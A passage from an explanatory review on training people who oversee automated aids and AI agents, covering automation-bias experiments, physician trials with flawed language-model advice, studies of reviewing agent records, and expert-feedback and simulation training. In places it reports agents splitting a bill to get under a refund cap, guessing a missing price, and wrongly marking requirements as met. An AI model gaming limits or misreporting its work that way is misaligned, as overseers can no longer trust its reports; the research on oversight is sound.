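The researchers compare this to people looking straight at something and failing to notice it. But someone who read the nitrogen flow correctly and then forgot it, or who rebuilt her memory from the diagnosis she had just accepted, would have given the same answers to the questionnaire. The timing data make inattention more likely, and so does the fact that only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings, though the questionnaire result depends on just four people.

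If the effect is real, telling overseers to open the evidence would prevent only some of their errors. An employee can open every receipt and not notice that two claims come from the same night, and software that records whether she opened them would rate her as careful. A trainer could instead ask her to state what the receipt shows before she accepts the claim. The researchers did roughly this when they stopped the simulation, but they asked afterwards.

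### What explanation achieved without exposure

In the Berlin experiments, the experimenters gave a short warning that failures could occur and that participants should check. Better teaching might close some of the gap. *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes two relevant experiments.

Her participants were students doing a simplified version of a pilot's work. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. An automated aid announced these events and displayed what to do. The experimenters told the students that the map and gauges were always right but that the aid was not always right.

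In the experiment with 80 students, the aid did not announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students working without any aid. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations. Students had clearly taken in the warning, because they estimated that the aid gave correct directions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed its mistakes, so changing what people believe about a system's reliability evidently doesn't guarantee that they will check it.

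Beliefs may still have mattered. According to the table in Skitka's report, students who estimated that the aid made more wrong recommendations tended to make fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), but the accompanying text describes the opposite relationship.

In the other experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs and received one of three kinds of instruction. The figures are average commission errors out of six:

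- The students could check the aid's recommendations: 3.84.
- The students must check them: 3.31.
- The students must check them, and people tend to rely too much on such aids and make two specific errors, which the experimenters described along with ways to avoid them: 2.59.

The students who heard about the two errors made about a third fewer commission errors than those given the ordinary instructions, and significantly fewer than those who were only ordered to check. An on-screen "Verify" message next to every recommendation made no difference, and neither did a second crew member. Skitka reports that a parallel simulator study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

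None of the three kinds of instruction affected omission errors. A plausible reason is that a recommendation reminds people of the lesson, whereas a missing announcement gives them no cue, so they have to keep checking the gauges on their own initiative. In AutoCAMS, exposure to missed alarms did produce this habit. This comes closest to showing that experience succeeded where explanation failed, but the comparison is between two different tasks, and the AutoCAMS result is based on about twenty people.

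Every student faced twelve failures in the test, six of each kind, and error rates remained high. Skitka mentions feedback only for the practice flights, so a student who followed a wrong recommendation in the test may never have found out. In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair left the fault in place, and the experimenter told the exposed group about the alarms they had missed. This suggests that a failure teaches people only if they discover it. An overseer who approves a wrong refund and never hears about it will think the agent worked correctly.

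Students who heard the lesson on the two errors also learned from it what the experimenters were looking for, and they took the test straight afterwards. Even so, they followed 43% of the wrong recommendations.

### Is automation bias beyond training?

In a widely quoted review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Their explanation is that when several tasks compete for attention, people take it away from the one the machine appears to be handling.

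Manzey also co-authored the Berlin experiments, in which exposure to failures reduced errors. In the 2012 paper, he and his colleagues cite the review to support their suggestion that designers of operator training consider experience with failures, so he evidently saw no contradiction between the review and the experiments.

No training in these experiments eliminated the errors. Two of the 44 students who had encountered a false diagnosis accepted another one, and two of the eleven who had encountered missed alarms still overlooked the next. Training overseers, however much they practise, can't ensure that every wrong action is caught, but an organisation that wants fewer to slip through can draw on these results, with caution about their size.

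"Simple practice" also differs from exposure to failures. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a loop in which correct advice raises trust, higher trust leads to less checking, and less checking usually does no harm, so people check still less. Practice with an aid that works well feeds this loop. A failure counteracts it, and affects trust more than any single success does. Ten hours of smooth practice could therefore leave an overseer more complacent than when she started, while a short session with one visible failure makes her more careful. The review's conclusion about practice is compatible with the Berlin results on exposure.

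The conflict is sharper for instructions. Orders to check achieve little, as the review says. Skitka's "must check" group did not do significantly better than the "could check" group, and in the 2012 paper more than two in five students accepted a false diagnosis after an explicit warning. But explaining the two errors cut commission errors by a third. The review's sentence doesn't fit that result if "prevented" means "reduced". It is true if "prevented" means "eliminated", but then it is little help in deciding whether a course is worth running.

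### How far to trust these results

Experiencing failures worked better than being warned about them in the two Berlin experiments that counted errors, but neither experiment compared it with a good lesson. The warned students got only a sentence or two, with no examples and no description of a missed alarm. Skitka's third group got something closer to teaching and improved without any staged failures. A fair test would explain specific failures in detail to one group and have another group experience the same failures in a simulation, with equal time for each. Both groups would then face familiar failures, new failures and plenty of sound advice.

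The share of people who accepted a false diagnosis also varied widely between experiments. Among those who had never encountered one before, it was roughly 74% in 2008, 43% in the earlier experiment of the 2012 paper, and 20% in the later one. All had been warned, and the simulation was nearly the same. These differences are larger than the benefit of exposure in the later experiment, which was about 16 percentage points. Skill at the underlying task may explain some of the differences, since the 2010 students first had to pass a test of manual diagnosis. If so, teaching overseers to do the agent's job may matter as much as showing them its failures.

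All of the participants in these experiments were students. As Manzey and colleagues argue, engineering students resemble control room operators, and the participants had trained for hours on AutoCAMS, so they were not complete novices. But no one's safety or money depended on their choices, and they knew they were in an experiment. They also returned to a screen where faults were certain to occur every few minutes. Someone who supervises an agent that is right nearly all the time has much less reason to keep looking.

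The delays were also short. In the 2008 experiment, training and testing took place in the same session, and in the 2010 experiment, the longest gap between the early failure and the final one was about two hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these effects develop over months and years in real work, and that they can't tell how the shorter timescale changed the results.

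## Does training help people catch the errors of current AI systems?

The automated aids in the older experiments named a fault or a repair, and people could check them against a gauge. A language model writes a fluent argument for its answer on almost any subject, and the reader often has no similar way to check it. Several research groups have tested whether people with some training, mostly doctors and medical students, catch a language model's errors. Research on agents has studied interfaces and everyday use, but not training.

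### Trained doctors and flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

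Three graders scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). First-choice diagnoses were also less accurate in the group given flawed advice (76.1% against 90.5%).

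These averages cover all six cases, but everyone received sound advice on three of them. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the flawed-advice group scored only about 62% on the other three. Some physicians also never saw the errors, since about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors. The loss among those who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably larger than 14 points.

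A language model's errors still lowered these physicians' scores after 20 hours of training. We can't tell from this study whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To test that, the researchers would have needed to give the same flawed advice to physicians who had not taken the course.

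The trial's registration, reproduced in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required the course to include at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice. The result therefore suggests that practice alone may not be enough. But people can practise with a chatbot for hours without finding out about any mistakes they missed, and in the AutoCAMS experiments the failures that improved students' checking were ones they knew about.

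The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect help from sound advice, not harm from flawed advice. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests how large that help can be. It assigned 60 physicians, all with AI training, to work with or without a language model, and 58 finished. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The participants and the model's answers differed between the trials, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but it is possible that physicians with flawed advice still did better than they would have done alone.

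In that earlier trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who were using it, so the physicians must have overruled or ignored some good advice. A course that only shifted their criterion, making them warier, could have lowered their scores further. The researchers concluded that the result underscores the need for AI education, but both groups had that education, so the trial measured the value of having the model.

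Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students that included a group without AI help. Misleading AI explanations made students' diagnoses less accurate than those of the group without help, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement. The students knew little medicine, however, and knowing the subject seems to offer some protection against such errors.

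The best figures on whether experience helps people catch AI errors come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The drop was more than a third smaller for the very experienced readers, but they still rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly. Their experience came from years of reading mammograms, and it isn't clear how much of that protection a short course on AI could provide.

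### A cue that marks the doubtful case

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a different remedy. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and this time both groups received them. One group also saw two cues, a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour.

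According to the registry entry, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), the colour of the light depends on the mean confidence rating that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) give the recommendation. The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models give a rating of 100%.

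Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be anywhere from trivial to very large. This result doesn't show that the cues recovered half of the 14-point loss that flawed advice caused in 2025, because the 2026 trial had no group with error-free advice and its own loss is therefore unknown.

The light may help because it shows a physician which recommendation to doubt. After a course, she knows only that some recommendations will be wrong, and she has to work out which ones while short of time. This would also explain why the "Verify" message in Skitka's experiment changed nothing, since it appeared beside every recommendation and so gave no information about the case at hand. The general accuracy figure may also have contributed to the benefit, but the researchers gave both cues to the same people,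 so they can't separate the effects.

The trial measured what a cue adds to training, because every physician had to have at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice before taking part. It therefore does not show that a cue works better than a course, and the physicians may have needed the course to know what to do with a red light. The three models made the judgement that the course was supposed to teach, and the researchers did not test the physicians again with the light switched off, so there is no evidence that the physicians' own judgement improved.

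That would be fine if the models were reliable, but the trial was a fairly favourable test. People had planted the errors, and a second model may well spot planted errors more easily than the kind of mistakes language models tend to make themselves. If all three models shared a misconception, the light would turn green over a wrong diagnosis, giving the physician one more reason to accept it. Training overseers to work with such warnings should include cases in which the warning fails, for the same reason that the Berlin researchers recommended showing failures of every function.

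### A lecture, a chatbot and one case

Medical schools have started to combine explanation with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot exercise with 185 second-year students who had not yet begun clinical placements. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a patient case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses before they had access to an AI chatbot and again afterwards, and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

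Shortly after a lecture on AI's limitations, students were more accurate overall with the chatbot than on their own. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and did not change for 94, so more than a quarter of the students whose accuracy changed did worse. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They could tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made their answers more accurate.

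The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the lecture helped or whether the exercise taught students anything they would use on their next case. Some students may have improved just because they considered the case a second time. The students who did worst at first improved the most, but low scorers tend to improve on a second attempt even without training in between.

Still, unlike in the physician trials, students in this exercise committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so a teacher can see who switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one and go through it with them. Hayden and colleagues suggest following such practice with a discussion led by teaching staff. That seems sensible, but the pilot didn't measure its effect.

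### Checking what an agent did

When an agent finishes a task, the overseer usually has an answer and a record of the steps that led to it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that browses the web for its user and lists its actions with summaries and screenshots.

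In the first study, participants gave the agent three set tasks at once. One was to work out what a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Repairing an error is a separate skill from noticing it, and a course that scores only detection would not measure repair. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

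The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's record for participants judging the answers to finished tasks. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The explanations people wrote are more informative than these percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still make a mistake such as misreading a price.

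In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record, linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot, and compared this version with the ordinary record. Each participant judged four answers in each format, two of which were wrong, and had about five minutes for each answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary record | Record with checklist |
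|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The better display did not help anyone catch more errors. It may have saved time, although with so few people the saving could be chance. With the checklist, participants were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the ones they caught, so it clearly didn't alert them to their mistakes. One likely reason is that the checklist followed the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick when the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

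With the ordinary record, the pooled figures give a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.64, almost the same lean towards acceptance as Yan found among people approving actions one by one. The participants were experienced and knew they were being tested on finding errors, yet they missed nearly half of them. Many checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched the screenshot, and overlooked a mistake elsewhere in the process. So an overseer could practise asking what the agent assumed, which sources it didn't consult, and where an error would do the most damage, before checking whatever is easiest to check.

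Errors that break something are much easier to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a defect that made the checks fail in others, and had a "silent" defect that passed the checks in the rest. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it, much as the Berlin students looked at the right gauge and still accepted the false diagnosis.

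Daily work therefore gives people plenty of practice at responding to visible failures, but it may teach them little about hidden ones. In interviews before the experiment, one person said they rarely looked at what an agent was doing unless it wasn't working. Another said that once catching an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. That sounds like failure exposure in ordinary work, but Dissanayake and colleagues say they don't know whether such vigilance lasts.

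### What users pick up from experience

If practice on the job built judgement, experienced users of agents should supervise them better than newcomers. Anthropic's usage data show only that experienced users approve individual actions less often and interrupt more. They may interrupt more because they have learned to spot trouble, or just because they have become quicker to step in. Usage logs record when a person stepped in but not whether she was right to, so nobody can calculate d′ from them.

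Part of the change may come from people adjusting a setting to suit themselves rather than from a change in judgement. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's analysis, notes that the product asked users to approve every action by default. The default has since changed on several plans, so someone who starts now has a different first month from the people in the data.

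The way people supervise also determines which errors they can practise on. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. A better strategy can therefore reduce the number of problematic actions people face without making them more skilled at correcting the rest.

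### Reading about an AI partner or practising with one

No published trial appears to have compared practice against reading as ways to train people who supervise language-model agents. The 2026 studies of agents tested people with the skills they already had. The closest evidence comes from games in which a person works with a simpler AI.

*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of learning an unfamiliar logistics game with an AI agent. Some participants received early guidance on how to use the agent's help, and the others learned at their own pace. Guided participants worked with the agent more robustly and tended to score higher. It also mattered when participants called on the agent, most of all in the highest-stakes periods of the game.

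This is a reason to give overseers guidance as well as a simulator, but it is weak evidence about catching errors. The outcome was a game score, and the researchers found the effect of timing only when they went back over the data. Participants were also learning the game itself, so the guidance may have helped them with that. No participants learned by reading alone.

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, did include a reading group. Sixty people, mostly keen players of video games, flew a simulated aircraft alongside a second one that an AI partner controlled. They had to identify targets on a map, and could take damage when they flew close enough to identify an enemy's weapons. Before four scored rounds of four minutes each, the researchers prepared three groups of 20 in different ways:

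- One group read a six-page document on how the partner chose its path and its targets, and on its strengths and weaknesses.
- One group played a practice round with the partner.
- One group had neither, and played a practice round alone.

Average scores were 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised with the partner and 1,275 for the unprepared group. Individual scores varied too much for these differences to be meaningful. On a three-question quiz about what the partner would do next, both prepared groups averaged about 1.85 and the unprepared group 1.50, a difference that could also be chance.

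The groups did play differently, especially in the first two rounds. The partner's aircraft was sturdier, and both prepared groups were quicker to give it the dangerous work. The readers adopted this plan fastest, but stuck to it so firmly that many missed the highest scores, which required taking some risk themselves. Eight of them said they had needed a round or two before they could use the document. People who had practised could describe what the partner did but had less idea why. They were also more willing to let it run on its own, because they had tried that mode when nothing was at stake. Some of the others didn't dare to try it once the points counted.

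Overseers who let an agent run more are doing better only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it. The partner followed fixed rules and the researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show which group would have noticed one. The four scored rounds also gave the readers considerable practice, and by the end the three groups were playing much alike.

In the experiment, seven participants directed the partner so constantly that they neglected their own aircraft, a mistake that tests of error-catching don't measure. They were often overwhelmed, and some lost the round. Bowers and colleagues recommend preparing people with a document, structured training and time to explore freely, but they did not test this combination.

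## How does practice turn into judgement, and when is reading enough?

In the flying game, one practice round and a six-page document prepared people about equally well to work with the AI partner. Practice evidently doesn't build judgement automatically. Psychologists have studied for decades why some people learn a great deal from experience while others mainly become more confident.

### When experience produces sound judgement

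Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in expert judgement and Gary Klein for documenting its successes, so they expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Instead, they agreed on two conditions for sound intuition. The work has to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, and people need long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

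In their account, intuition is recognition. A cue brings earlier cases to mind, and those cases suggest what is going on. They describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests turned positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but researchers found the cues by questioning them about particular babies. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An overseer could acquire the same kind of skill, so that when she sees a hotel claim for slightly less than the nightly cap, she remembers the split bill and looks for the other half.

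Practice can improve judgement even when the cues are uncertain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they get better at telling which bets are favourable, and a borderline decision about an agent is a similar bet.

Experience teaches very little without valid cues. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Skill can also be uneven within one job. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. A programmer who is good at judging an agent's code may therefore be poor at judging the emails it sends to customers. She may not notice, because people feel confident about bad intuitions as well as good ones.

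Feedback can also mislead, and the psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings where this happens "wicked". Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), Hogarth also counted a setting as wicked if it gives no feedback. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a later version by Hogarth and two colleagues, based on how closely the setting where people learn matches the one where they apply the lesson.

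### Why approving an agent's work teaches so little

Ordinary oversight probably offers some valid cues. An amount just under a limit, an estimate where a price should be, or a recipient outside the company will usually deserve a second look, whichever model runs the agent. Other cues are less durable because a developer can replace the model overnight, and a phrase that used to accompany guesswork may then no longer indicate it.

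Feedback is the bigger problem. Take the untrained overseer from the earlier refund example, who pauses 60% of wrong refunds. Out of 1,000 refunds, 100 are wrong, and she catches 60 of those. Suppose she hears about a tenth of the 40 she misses, through complaints or audit queries. She would then know of 60 catches and 4 misses, so it would look to her as if she catches 94% of wrong refunds. She wouldn't learn from her daily work that the true figure is 60%.

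Her unnecessary pauses are even harder to notice. She stopped 90 sound refunds, and checking them cost $1,350 at the earlier figure of $15 each, but nobody totals this. If she refuses a refund without checking it, she never finds out whether it was sound.

Some of the feedback an overseer gets may resemble the physician's. Vasudev and colleagues found that interruptions often ruined runs that would have succeeded. If she interrupts such a run and then watches it fail, she will probably conclude that she was right to worry. She will probably draw the same conclusion if the agent apologises and changes course whenever someone challenges it.

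Hendrick's *In Praise of Artificial Learning* argues that natural environments are not designed for learning. A refund queue, for example, exists to pay refunds. In a simulation, the trainer knows which refunds are wrong and can tell the trainee immediately, even after an approval, when the real job gives no feedback. This works for clear cases, but borderline decisions may have no agreed answer, and trainers in other fields have used the reasoning of experienced people instead.

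### Comparing decisions with experts

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised the method now called ShadowBox to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe how it works:

1. A panel of experts works through a scenario in advance. At each decision point the experts rank several options and write down their reasons.
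2. The trainee works through the same scenario, which stops at the same points, and ranks the same options. Some questions ask what to do, and others ask which goal comes first, which cue to watch or what information to get.
3. She writes down her reasons before she sees anyone else's.
4. She then sees the experts' ranking and reasons, with a minority view if they disagreed.
5. She writes down what the experts noticed that she had missed, and the scenario continues.

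A scenario for an overseer might stop when an agent proposes a $300 refund on an item that came back three days late. The trainee could approve it, ask for the courier's record, refuse it or refer it to a manager. One expert might rank asking for the record first, because a late delivery would change which policy applies. A trainee who approved the refund because $300 seemed a small sum would learn that she could easily have checked whether the delivery was late.

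Researchers have evaluated the method by measuring how often trainees' choices match those of the experts.

| Trainees | Training | With expert feedback | Without expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 new fire officers | Four scenarios in one day | Score of 86.9 on the last scenario | Score of 73.6 |
| About 60 Marines | Four scenarios in about 3 hours | 59% agreement on the last scenario | 44% |
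| 30 soldiers | Four scenarios in about 47 minutes | 58% on the last scenario, 48% on the first | No such group |
| 83 trainee social workers | Complex child protection scenarios | Accuracy rose from 31% to 75% | Rose from 32% to 63% |

Klein and Borders reported the first three results, two from their own studies and one from Hintze's. The last comes from *How can we help novice child protection social workers to see situations* (Whittaker, Moser and colleagues, 2021), a randomised trial with video feedback from experienced practitioners.

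Expert feedback helped in each of the three studies with a comparison group. The gain among the Marines was moderate (0.63 standard deviations). Their scenarios had only three or four decision points each, so the 15-point gap amounts to about half a decision per scenario. The social workers' results suggest that making decisions and giving reasons can help even without feedback, since the group without it gained 31 points and feedback added about 13 more. But their last scenario may have been easier, and the Marines without feedback didn't improve as a group. Of those 31 Marines, 14 did better on the last scenario than on the first and 17 did worse. The soldiers had no comparison group, so their 10-point gain is weak evidence that the method works.

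The Marine study has other weaknesses. Its authors work for the firms that develop ShadowBox. Every Marine who received feedback came from one base, while the comparison group came from two. The researchers also dropped five of their eight experts because their answers didn't reflect the training's intended approach of winning civilians' trust. Those five had extensive combat experience but little practice in cooperating with civilians. So the training taught a particular set of priorities as well as skill in reading a situation, and another panel would have marked different answers as good.

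Anyone setting up such a panel for overseers would face the same choice. A panel of fraud investigators would teach trainees to pause agents more often than a panel of customer-service managers would. Trainees could then agree more with their panel merely because their threshold for pausing had shifted. Klein and Borders also acknowledge that agreeing with experts is not the same as performing well at work, which neither they nor Whittaker and colleagues measured.

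### What the simulation trials compare

Medicine has far more evidence on practice than any other field considered here, but how much practice seems to help depends on what the comparison group was doing. Researchers usually report the results as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A difference of 0.8 means that the average person who trained in a simulation does better than 79% of the comparison group.

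Cook, Hatala and colleagues (2011), in *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education*, pooled studies that mostly compared simulation with no training. Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook (2023), in *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals*, pooled 59 randomised trials that tested simulation against traditional teaching on the same topic, and compared their results with the older ones.

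| Outcome | Advantage over no training (2011) | Advantage over traditional teaching (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge tests | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Time taken | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| Process, such as efficiency | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Results as rated by experts, such as a successful procedure | 1.18 | 1.16 |

Simulation's advantage in knowledge is less than half as large when the other group has had a lesson, which makes sense because a lecture can convey much of what a written test covers. The advantage in expert-rated results hardly shrinks, which suggests that lessons do much less for performance. But the two analyses cover different studies from different decades, so the gap between the columns is only a rough measure of what traditional teaching achieves.

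Other reviews are less encouraging. *Airway management education* finds an advantage of only 0.30 over other teaching for trainees' performance in managing a patient's breathing, and no significant difference in speed. *Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Teaching Methods in Learning Obstetric Emergencies Among Healthcare Students* reports an average gain in knowledge of 0.84, but also that a new study in a comparable setting could find anything from −0.36 to 2.05. A company that copies a successful course might therefore see no benefit.

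For overseers, the most relevant simulations are virtual patients, computer programs in which a trainee questions and examines a simulated patient, then makes a diagnosis. In the 2023 analysis, these had the largest effect of any type (1.28), but that figure rests on seven results from relatively weak studies. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which virtual patients did much better than no training, but at best slightly better than simulations with human participants. The earlier analysis also found that trainees learned more from programs that offered practice and feedback than from those that didn't.

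Simulated practice can also replace some real work. *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* describes three studies that compared whole courses with more or less simulation. Results were similar in two, and students with more simulation did better in the third. This is reassuring for having overseers practise before they have a live agent to supervise. The results don't show that overseers will remember the training, and the 2023 analysis covered only tests taken immediately afterwards.

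### Training that encourages mistakes

Simulations usually let trainees make mistakes, and some courses encourage them to. In error management training, people explore a task with little guidance, and the instructor tells them that mistakes are a useful part of learning. This differs from failure exposure, in which trainees encounter the system's mistakes rather than their own.

A 2008 meta-analysis by Keith and Frese, *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, pooled 24 studies that compared error management training with either step-by-step training designed to avoid errors or exploration without encouragement to make them. The average advantage was 0.44 standard deviations, rising to 0.80 on tasks that differed in structure from those in the training. Overseers need this advantage on unfamiliar tasks because nobody can list every way an agent may fail. However, in much of this research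 people learned to use software, where they find out at once if they click the wrong menu item, while an overseer who approves a wrong refund usually doesn't find out so quickly.

### What reading does better

Some things an overseer needs to know are plain facts, such as which folders the agent can open, how much it can refund without approval, and whether a sent payment can be recalled. She could discover these in a simulation, but reading a page of text is faster and leaves fewer gaps.

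Reading is also an efficient way to learn about rare failures. Suppose an agent splits a bill to get under a cap in one run out of 50. A trainee who practises on ordinary runs would need 35 of them for an even chance of seeing this at least once, and 114 for a 90% chance. She could read about it in a handbook in a few seconds. A trainer can plant the failure in practice runs, but only if someone has already identified and described it.

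Written material can even teach some of what experts know but can't put into words. Researchers drew out the neonatal nurses' cues and turned them into an instruction programme for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely, which shows that hospitals wanted it but not that it worked. A 1950 study by Bloom and Broder, which Klein and Borders describe, provides a little more evidence. Bloom and Broder gave students who did badly on difficult multiple-choice tests the recorded thoughts of successful students working through the questions. The weaker students' scores rose, though they were given no advice on how to improve.

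These records were a form of worked example, a problem shown with its solution and the steps to reach it. In a 1985 study by Sweller and Cooper, algebra beginners who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than those who had practised solving problems themselves. The usual explanation is that a beginner searching for a solution has little attention left to notice the problem's structure. The advantage didn't extend to problems with a different structure, and it fades with experience. Kalyuga and colleagues found in 2001 that trade apprentices learned more from worked examples at first, but more from solving problems once they knew the subject.

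Practice is therefore not always better for beginners, at least in well-structured subjects such as algebra. Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook cite evidence that highly realistic simulations may also make trainees overconfident if introduced early, and that a gradual progression from simple to realistic exercises works well.

Reading isn't enough when nothing in the situation reminds the overseer of what she read, as when the aid in Skitka's experiments failed to announce an event. She can read that agents sometimes skip a receipt and still not think of it when work is quiet. Reading is probably enough for facts she can look up when a prompt raises the question. She needs practice to notice problems without a prompt, and to make decisions where the facts are clear but how much weight to give them isn't.

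### A possible sequence

These findings suggest an order for training overseers, although the evidence for the steps is uneven.

| Step | What the overseer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Studies a short document on the agent's permissions, its known failures and the cost of each kind of mistake | Indirect. Lessons reduced some errors with older automated aids, and a document changed how people played alongside an AI partner. |
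| Study worked cases | Follows recorded runs in which an expert explains each decision to allow, question or stop an action | Good for beginners in algebra and technical trades. No trial with overseers of agents. |
| Practise | Commits to a decision and a reason, then learns at once whether the action was wrong and what experts would have done | The strongest of the four: the Berlin experiments, the medical trials and Klein and Borders. None used language-model agents. |
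| Discuss | Compares reasons with other trainees and an experienced overseer | Weak. Mostly trainees' opinions. |

The evidence for discussion is largely that people enjoyed the courses that used it. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes a ShadowBox-style course in which Scottish doctors watched videos of experienced colleagues and discussed them in small groups. Comments from 95 doctors were mostly favourable, but the researchers didn't test the doctors' judgement. Teachers noticed that the doctors criticised an expert on video more freely than they would have criticised a colleague, which could help overseers who are reluctant to question a senior person's approvals. Klein and Borders believe that small groups with a skilled facilitator learn more than people using ShadowBox alone, but say they have no data on this. In the 2023 meta-analysis, simulations had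 smaller effects when an instructor taught during the exercise (0.60) than when none did (1.13). That result compares different studies and doesn't cover discussion afterwards, but it is a reason to let trainees finish deciding before anyone starts explaining.

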